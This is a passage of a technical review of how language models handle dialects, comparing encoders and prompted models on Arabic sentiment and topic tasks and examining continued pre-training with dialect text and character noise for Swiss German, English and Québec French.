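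| Variety | XLM-R, accuracy | XLM-R, F1 | GPT-4, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisian | 94.6 | 94.6 | 87.0 |
| Jordanian | 89.1 | 89.0 | 91.3 |
| Algerian | 84.7 | 84.7 | 85.8 |
| Standard Arabic | 84.0 | 72.9 | 71.6 |
| Saudi | 83.4 | 67.7 | 75.9 |
| Tunisian in Latin letters | 79.8 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| Moroccan | 77.4 | 55.6 | 61.7 |
| Egyptian | 69.0 | 47.9 | 27.2 |
| South Levantine | 58.9 | 32.7 | 62.0 |

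The nine varieties come from eight separate collections, and nearly every variety has its own kind of text, so these results shouldn't be read as a ranking of dialects by difficulty. The Lebanese texts are reviews of services, the Saudi texts are customers' opinions of banks during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the Egyptian texts are tweets. Tunisian appears twice, once in Latin letters, and XLM-R's two Tunisian scores are 15 points apart.

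The collections also differ in their labels. All distinguish positive from negative, but some add "neutral", and one also has "objective". The Lebanese reviews are labelled from 1 to 5, and telling a 3 from a 4 is much harder than telling praise from complaint, whatever the dialect. XLM-R scores highest on the Tunisian, Jordanian and Algerian collections, where its accuracy and F1 are almost identical, as one would expect if each has just two labels of similar frequency. In the other collections its F1 is 11 to 26 points lower than its accuracy, so it probably does well on common labels and badly on rare ones.

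The encoders learned from the pooled training data of all nine varieties, so the scores don't measure transfer to a dialect absent from training either. They can't be used to calculate how much performance drops from the standard variety to a dialect, or how much lower it is when a model is trained only on other varieties.

Srivastava and Chiang ran a test closer to real transfer. They reduced all the labels to positive and negative, left out texts marked neutral or objective, and trained only on Standard Arabic. With Llama 2 and the same simple classifier as for topics, accuracy was 81.7% on Standard Arabic and averaged 54.5% on the dialects. Further pre-training on Arabic text added at most 5 points to that average. The Lebanese reviews, which ranked last in the DialectBench table with five labels, had the highest accuracy of the dialect sets with two, at 65.7%, so the label scheme evidently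 explains much of their poor DialectBench result. By contrast, accuracy on Algerian fell from 84.7% with Algerian examples in the training data to 41.1% without them, although the two figures come from different models.

The 27-point drop in sentiment isn't directly comparable to the 4- or 5-point drop in topics. The topic test uses the same sentences in every variety, while the sentiment test takes a classifier trained on one collection and runs it on reviews, tweets and comments from others. Merging the labels doesn't remove that difference. Some of the 27 points must come from the change of subject and source, and finding out how many would require a translated sentiment test.

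### Prompted models against fine-tuned encoders

Since DialectBench concentrated on encoders, Faisal and Anastasopoulos also tested GPT-4 and Aya-101 (an open generative model trained on 101 languages) on seven of its tasks. They gave each of these two generative models a short instruction, the list of possible labels and a few worked examples, usually three, with no further training. They kept the instructions as plain as possible so that the scores would reflect the models' abilities rather than the wording. The table shows each model's average with its best setup.

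| Task | mBERT | XLM-R | GPT-4 | Aya-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics, 38 varieties (F1) | 75.3 | 73.1 | 84.9 | 79.2 |
| Sentiment, nine varieties (accuracy) | 78.8 | 80.1 | 69.1 | 65.8 |

GPT-4 leads on topics by almost 10 points, largely because the encoders failed on some languages. On Central Kurdish, for example, it scored 78.2 and the better encoder scored 19.4. The better prompted model for each variety leads the better encoder by 7.7 points on average, or by 4.0 without the four Kurdish and Sotho varieties. On English, Dutch and Chinese, the encoders are 3 to 4 points ahead.

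GPT-4's scores also vary less within a group of varieties. Its average gap between a standard and its relatives is 2.9%, compared with 12.5% for mBERT by the same calculation. GPT-4's percentage is reliable here because it scored at least 72 on every standard. It scored as high on Moroccan Arabic as on Standard Arabic. The largest gaps are in Kurdish (12%) and between North and South Azerbaijani (10%). GPT-4 averaged 84.9 with English examples and 82.1 with examples in the tested variety or its standard.

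GPT-4 may owe part of this lead to training on the test sentences, since FLORES is a public collection. Faisal and Anastasopoulos raise the possibility of such contamination for a different task, dialect identification. It would distort the comparison between varieties more if the training data included mainly the well-known translations than if it included all of them.

The encoders score 11 points higher on sentiment. Faisal and Anastasopoulos attribute this to the larger number of labels in some collections and to the large language models' limited grasp of the dialects. Dialect can't account for GPT-4 scoring 12 points below XLM-R on Standard Arabic. GPT-4 also scored 3 points above XLM-R on the Lebanese reviews, which have the most labels, so the number of labels doesn't explain all of the results either.

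A more likely cause is that the meaning of labels such as "neutral" and "objective" depends on the annotators of each collection. A fine-tuned encoder learns the annotators' habits from many examples, while GPT-4 had only three per label. A five-point rating, by contrast, needs little explanation. The extreme case is the Egyptian tweets, of which GPT-4 labelled only 27% correctly. XLM-R reached 69% accuracy on them but an F1 of just 48, which suggests that most of the tweets share one label and that XLM-R had learned to favour it. Without these tweets, XLM-R's lead over GPT-4 shrinks from 11 to 7 points.

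Prompted models can also fail for reasons unrelated to understanding. In the original DialectBench, the small generative model Mistral 7B scored 0.0 on the Lebanese reviews. The published prompt lists "positive, negative, neutral" as the possible answers, but the correct answers were numbers, so probably none of the model's answers could match. Aya-101 was right on only 25% of the same reviews, although it did better than GPT-4 on the Jordanian, Algerian and Moroccan texts.

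The encoders' lead is even larger in dialect identification, where mBERT has an F1 of 65.7 and GPT-4 has 27.9. In the Arabic part, the models had to choose among 26 labels, 25 of them for cities, after seeing one example of each. Aya-101 labeled about half of all the sentences as Sudanese Arabic, whatever their origin. Giving it dialect descriptions written by GPT-4 and more examples raised its average F1 on the Arabic labels only from 2.2 to 5.7.

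GPT-4 and Aya-101 are long out of date. Even Srivastava and Chiang, writing in 2026, used models from 2023 and 2024. The newer of these, Qwen2, did better than Llama 2 on both Arabic tasks before any further pre-training. Its score dropped 3 points on topics and 21 on sentiment from Standard Arabic to the dialects, compared with 4 and 27 for Llama 2. Today's models are much stronger and should do at least as well on topics as GPT-4 did. For sentiment, a model can't learn from better Arabic alone where the annotators of one Egyptian collection drew the line between "neutral" and "objective".

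## Further pre-training on distorted and dialectal text

A model pre-trained on little or no dialect text starts fine-tuning at a disadvantage. Developers can reduce this disadvantage through continued pre-training, which means training the model on more unlabelled text before fine-tuning it for a task. They can use real dialect text, which is scarce, or distort standard text, which is plentiful. For written Swiss German, real dialect text has brought larger gains than distorted text, but in labelling words rather than classifying whole sentences.

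### Encoders trained on real Swiss German

Vamvas and colleagues collected 18 million tokens of Swiss German from web pages and tweets, added about as much Standard German news, and continued pre-training several multilingual encoders on this text. They then tested the encoders on three tasks. In part-of-speech tagging, the encoder labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, after fine-tuning on Standard German only. In dialect identification, it assigns a text to Basel, Bern, Lucerne or Zurich. In retrieval, it searches 1,997 candidates for the Swiss German translation of a German sentence, without any fine-tuning.

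| Encoder | Tagging | Dialect identification | Retrieval, Bern | Retrieval, Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 52.6 | 47.2 | 60.6 | 75.7 |
| XLM-R, with Swiss German text | 86.9 | 62.1 | 91.1 | 96.0 |
| CANINE | 46.7 | 59.0 | 92.8 | 94.8 |
| CANINE, with Swiss German text | 60.9 | 60.8 | 96.4 | 96.9 |
| SwissBERT, German adapter | 64.8 | 61.3 | 66.1 | 82.2 |
| SwissBERT, Swiss German adapter | 83.2 | 62.0 | 82.9 | 92.4 |

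Further pre-training raised XLM-R's tagging score by 34 points. The model's gain on dialect identification is less certain, because its scores before the extra training had a standard deviation of 15 points across runs. CANINE, which reads single characters instead of subword tokens, found more than 92% of the translations before any training on Swiss German. This fits the idea that tokenizers cause much of the trouble with dialect spelling, but CANINE was also the worst tagger before and after the extra training.

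Vamvas, Graën and Sennrich (2023) trained SwissBERT on 21 million Swiss news articles in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Each language has its own adapter, a small set of weights in every layer, and all languages share the remaining weights. The articles contained no Swiss German, but developers can add an adapter for another language later without changing the shared weights. Adding one for Swiss German gave 97.5% of the average score that Vamvas and colleagues got by updating all of SwissBERT's weights.

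None of these tests covers intent, topic or sentiment classification. XLM-R's 34-point gain doesn't predict how much an intent classifier would improve, because a tagger has to label every word correctly, while one or two recognisable words can be enough to identify a command.

### Dialect text against noisy text

Aepli and Sennrich (2021) proposed adding character noise in pre-training and ran the most direct comparison between real dialect text and distorted standard text, both in *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Transfer Between Closely Related Languages by Injecting Character-Level Noise*. They prepared a German BERT in four ways, fine-tuned it for tagging on Standard German, and tested it on Swiss German. The fine-tuning sentences were either clean or had random letter changes in 15% of the words.

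| Continued pre-training | Clean fine-tuning | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 72.8 |
| Standard German news | 52.1 | 71.1 |
| Standard German news with noise | 53.9 | 70.5 |
| Swiss German web text | 72.1 | 82.1 |

When the fine-tuning data was clean, further pre-training on real Swiss German text added 21 points, while noisy German text added 3. Adding noise to the fine-tuning data helped as much as pre-training on the dialect text, and doing both worked best. Once the fine-tuning data contained noise, further pre-training on noisy German no longer helped.

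The errors suggest that this happened because the tagger trained without noise had learned that unknown words are usually names or foreign words. The Swiss German article "d" (the) occurred in the German training data only as a French word, so the tagger labelled it as foreign. After training with noise, it relied more on the surrounding words. A classifier that labels whole sentences does not learn this tendency, because it does not label individual words.

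Aepli and Sennrich also tested noise when fine-tuning mBERT to classify Romanian and Moldovan news by topic. Noise raised accuracy from 63.3 to 68.5 when mBERT learned from Moldovan news and labelled Romanian articles, and from 81.7 to 83.0 in the other direction. In Srivastava and Chiang's later experiment, every noise setting lowered the score on Moldovan articles. The 1.3-point gain could be chance, since Aepli and Sennrich give one figure per setting. The 5.2-point gain is less likely to be chance, but it doesn't conflict with Srivastava and Chiang's results, because they never trained on Moldovan news.

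### Extra layers for noisy text

In *BERTwich*, Srivastava and Chiang (2023) tried to help BERT learn more from noisy text by adding one untrained layer below its twelve layers and one above. They then continued pre-training on about a tenth of Wikipedia, in which each letter had a 5% chance of being changed. They fine-tuned on German voice commands with five levels of noise and tested on 300 commands per dialect. The table gives intent accuracy with no noise in fine-tuning and at the best noise level.

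| Encoder | South Tyrolean, clean | South Tyrolean, best noise | Swiss German, clean | Swiss German, best noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German BERT | 79.9 | 95.0 | 59.7 | 90.1 |
| With noisy pre-training | 81.6 | 95.1 | 72.4 | 86.6 |
| With noisy pre-training and two new layers | 83.3 | 97.9 | 73.7 | 86.1 |

On Swiss German, noisy fine-tuning alone did best. Noisy pre-training helped a lot when the fine-tuning data was clean, but it lowered the score when the fine-tuning data was noisy too. On South Tyrolean, the new layers added about 3 points to an already high score. Srivastava and Chiang ran each kind of pre-training only once, so differences of 3 or 4 points may partly be due to chance.

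In the first row, the score for Swiss German is 20 points lower than for the other dialect, which adds to the suspicion that the team's earlier paper on noise swapped German BERT's scores for the two.

### Five kinds of training text for Llama 2

In 2026 Srivastava and Chiang moved from encoders to Llama 2, the generative model from the Arabic tests above. They continued its pre-training on German, Italian and Arabic web pages, with about 82 million tokens per run. They trained small extra matrices alongside the original weights, which stayed unchanged, a method called LoRA. They then froze the model and, as in the Arabic tests, trained a logistic regression on its averaged vectors, using only standard-variety examples without noise. Any gain on dialects must therefore come from better vectors.

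They compared the unchanged model with five versions, one trained on clean text and four on distorted text. In the distorted training text, each document had a 50% chance of staying clean. The table shows how each distortion can change the pieces of "Regnet es heute" (is it raining today).

| Text | Pieces | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Reg, net, es, heute | Nothing |
| Character noise | Reg, net, es, hel, te | A random letter change turns "heute" into "helte" |
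| Subword dropout | Reg, net, es, he, ute | The spelling stays, but the tokenizer randomly skips some of the steps that join short pieces into longer ones |
| Subword replacement | Reg, zu, es, heute | A random piece from the model's list replaces "net" |
| Sound-based noise | Reg, net, ec, hö, uta | Spelling changes imitate regular sound differences between related varieties |
| Real South Tyrolean | Reg, nt, S, he, inte | |

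Character noise changed a quarter of the words on average. Srivastava and Chiang adjusted subword dropout and sound-based noise until both split text about as finely as character noise did, and limited subword replacement to 5% of subwords. The methods therefore differ in the kind of distortion rather than its strength.

The next table gives accuracy on the classification tasks, averaged over three runs for every version except the unchanged model. Each Arabic row is an average over seven dialects.

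| Test | Unchanged | Clean text | Character noise | Subword dropout | Subword replacement | Sound-based noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intents, Standard German | 94.2 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Intents, Bavarian | 62.8 | 71.7 | 77.8 | 67.2 | 69.9 | 72.3 |
| Intents, South Tyrolean | 67.6 | 72.5 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 74.4 |
| Intents, Swiss German | 53.0 | 51.9 | 60.0 | 51.3 | 51.2 | 55.5 |
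| Intents, Neapolitan | 70.4 | 74.1 | 76.5 | 72.7 | 74.0 | 75.5 |
| Topics, Arabic dialects | 73.9 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 76.1 | 76.5 | 76.4 |
| Sentiment, Arabic dialects | 54.5 | 59.1 | 59.3 | 59.4 | 58.7 | 59.0 |

The study also covered slot filling and name recognition, for a total of nine combinations of language and task. With five kinds of training text for each combination, 43 of 45 dialect averages beat the unchanged model, by 3.0 points on average. Scores on the standard varieties rose by 0.8 points.

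However, those 45 comparisons include further pre-training on clean text, which accounts for much of the benefit. Averaged over the nine combinations, clean text added 2.8 points and character noise added 4.3. The distorted versions beat clean text in only 17 of 36 comparisons. Character noise was clearly better in German, where it added 5.7 points on average over the three tasks, compared with 1.9 for clean text. In Italian and Arabic together, character noise added 3.6 points and clean text added 3.3.

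The strongest evidence for adding noise comes from Swiss German. Further pre-training on clean German text did not improve intent classification, while character noise raised the score by 7 points. Some of the corrected errors involve words that noise can't produce. The unchanged model's classifier labelled the South Tyrolean request "stell an Wecker af 10 in der friah" (set an alarm for 10 in the morning) as a restaurant booking, but after pre-training with character noise it correctly labelled it as an alarm. The model must already have learned "Wecker", and the noise probably made it less sensitive to the unusual spellings around the word.

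Every kind of text improved results on Arabic about equally. Llama 2's tokenizer splits both Standard Arabic and the dialects into pieces of 1.1 letters on average, so dialect spelling causes no extra fragmentation that training on noisy text could fix. More Arabic of any kind probably helped because Llama 2 had learned from little of it. Some of the sentiment gain only brought accuracy up to the level of random guessing, as on Algerian, where character noise raised it from 41.1% to 50.0% with two labels.

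A smaller check on Qwen2, a generative model with more multilingual pre-training, gave a similar result in German. Its average on dialect intents rose from 61.9 to 63.5 with clean text and to 70.3 with character noise. Scores on Arabic topics changed little. On Arabic sentiment, unlike in Llama 2, character noise raised the score by almost 6 points and clean text lowered it by 1. The Qwen2 check used a single run.

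### Similar vectors or better prediction

Srivastava and Chiang tested two explanations for the gains. One is that the model comes to represent a dialect sentence much like its standard version. They measured this with cosine similarity,

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where x and y are the vectors of the two sentences. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The other explanation is that the model simply becomes better at predicting text, which they measured in bits per character, where lower is better.

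In German, character noise raised similarity from 0.78 to 0.90, and clean text raised it to 0.85. Both improved the prediction of dialect text by about the same amount, from 3.6 bits per character to 3.2 and 3.3. Across dialects, the accuracy gains from character noise correlated strongly with the increase in similarity (r = 0.81) but not with better prediction (r = 0.01). The gains from clean text correlated with better prediction (r = 0.38) but only weakly with similarity.

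The numbers of data points behind these correlations are small. The significance test for a correlation uses

t = r √((n − 2) / (1 − r²)),

so the published r and p-value reveal n, the number of points. For r = 0.81 and p = 0.003, n is 11. This matches the dialects that have parallel sentences: three German ones, Neapolitan and seven Arabic ones. The correlations with prediction have about 32 points, one for each pairing of dialect and task.

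With 11 data points, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.81 runs from 0.41 to 0.95. The data points also fall into groups by language. Character noise raised similarity by 0.12 in German, 0.07 in Italian and 0.005 in Arabic, and raised accuracy by 10.1, 6.1 and 3.7 points respectively. Much of the correlation may therefore come from the contrast between German and Arabic, which also differ in script and task (intent classification for German and Italian, topic classification for Arabic). The similarity of the Arabic vectors started at 0.989, so it could hardly rise, yet South Levantine Arabic gained 7.6 points in accuracy, more than Swiss German.

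The evidence that clean text works differently is weaker still. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only 14% of the variation in the gains. With 11 points, a correlation has to exceed 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level, while 0.35 is enough with 32 points. The smaller sample could explain why no link with similarity was found for clean text.

Similarity should still matter for a frozen model, because if a dialect sentence and its standard version had identical vectors, the logistic regression would have to give both the same label. But cosine similarity counts every direction in the vector, while the classifier depends mainly on the few that separate its labels. In the BERTwich experiment, similarity and accuracy did not always change together. Noisy pre-training without new layers left the similarity between German and Swiss German sentences at 0.70, yet accuracy with clean fine-tuning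 rose from 59.7 to 72.4. Putting both new layers on top lowered similarity to 0.62, and accuracy was 71.9. Fine-tuning then changed all the weights, so the earlier vectors are less closely related to the final score.

English offers a further counterexample. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) used rules to rewrite Standard American English into five other varieties, and a model built to compare meanings gave each pair a similarity above 0.98. Language models still reasoned less well about problems in African American English than about the same problems in Standard American English. Forcing nine models to process the problems letter by letter widened the gap in five and narrowed it in four. These models had learned with subword tokens, which Yang removed only at test time, so the result doesn't rule out an advantage for models like CANINE. The similarity scores also came from a different model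 than the ones that did the reasoning.

Developers sometimes want dialects to have different vectors. In *Geographic Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models* (2024), Hofmann, Glavaš and colleagues continued pre-training encoders on social media posts, training them to predict each post's longitude and latitude as well as its hidden words. This improved the identification of closely related languages. For Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian, accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 69.4% after training on the same posts without locations. They didn't test topic or sentiment classification, where vectors that depend more on region could well be a disadvantage.

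### The Swiss German gap that remains

After training on text with character noise, the Llama 2 classifier is right on 95.5% of the German commands and 60.0% of the Swiss German ones, which narrows the gap from 41 points to 35.5. This result is hard to compare with XLM-R's 86.9% on Swiss German tagging after training on real dialect text, because almost everything differs between the two experiments. Llama 2 classified commands, while XLM-R tagged words. Llama 2 stayed frozen, while Vamvas and colleagues fine-tuned most of XLM-R's weights. The two models also start from different pre-training, since one is a generative model and the other an encoder. Aepli and Sennrich's tagging experiment keeps the encoder and task the same, and there real text beat noisy text by 18 points with clean fine-tuning. However, the source of the text still differs, since the Swiss German came from the web and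 the German from a bank's news corpus.

The frozen Llama 2 is also not the best classifier available. German BERT, a much smaller model, scored 88.6 on Swiss German in the VarDial competition after ordinary fine-tuning with noise. Srivastava and Chiang froze Llama 2 to isolate the effect of pre-training, and gave its classifier no noisy examples. A fair comparison would test Llama 2 on the same commands after training it on the 18 million Swiss German tokens, with and without noise in the labelled examples.

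### Where dialect text helps less

Researchers working on English first tried to do without dialect text. In *DADA*, Liu, Held and Yang (2023) trained separate adapters for individual linguistic features and combined them so that one model could handle several dialects. *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023) describes a network that generates an adapter from a linguist's description of a dialect, which was about as useful as 250 labelled examples per dialect.

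More recent work uses real text, with mixed results. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) continued the pre-training of three generative models on 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English and tested them on sentiment and sarcasm classification in British, Indian and Australian English.

| Model | Sentiment, before | Sentiment, after | Sarcasm, before | Sarcasm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
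| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 86.1 | 89.9 | 37.5 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 87.1 | 87.3 | 38.3 | 34.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 85.2 | 82.2 | 34.4 | 12.5 |

Only Qwen3 clearly gained. All three models lost 6 to 12 points on general language tests in standard English, and 4 to 11 on a version in African American English. The models already handled sentiment in these varieties well, so they had little to gain, and the extra training probably damaged some of their existing abilities.

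Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, found a similar pattern in Québec French. They trained LoRA matrices for nine models on 30 million tokens each and had the models choose the meaning of Québec expressions from ten options. Training on text from forums, social media and recorded speech lowered the score in eight of the nine models, by 4.0 points on average. It raised the score on standard French expressions in all nine, so testing only on standard French would have made the training look successful.

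The kind of text mattered more than the amount. CroissantLLM, the model that gained most, rose from 27.5 to 35.7 after further pre-training on literature, encyclopedia articles and news, but only to 28.2 after pre-training on informal text. Doubling an even mixture of the two kinds of text from 30 to 60 million tokens changed the score by 0.1. Leaving Québec literature out of the full mixture lowered the score from 33.7 to 28.3, probably because older books contain many of the expressions in the test. For voice commands or tweets, informal text might well be the better choice.

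How well the model predicted text did not indicate how much it gained on the expressions. When trained without the literature, CroissantLLM predicted unseen Québec text much better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 10.5 instead of 15.9, but scored 5 points lower on the expressions. The extra training also made the model worse at another task. After training on the formal text that helped most with the expressions, its score on yes-or-no questions about French passages fell from 56.2 to 37.7. That test has only 178 questions, but a loss of 18 points is too large to be due to chance alone.
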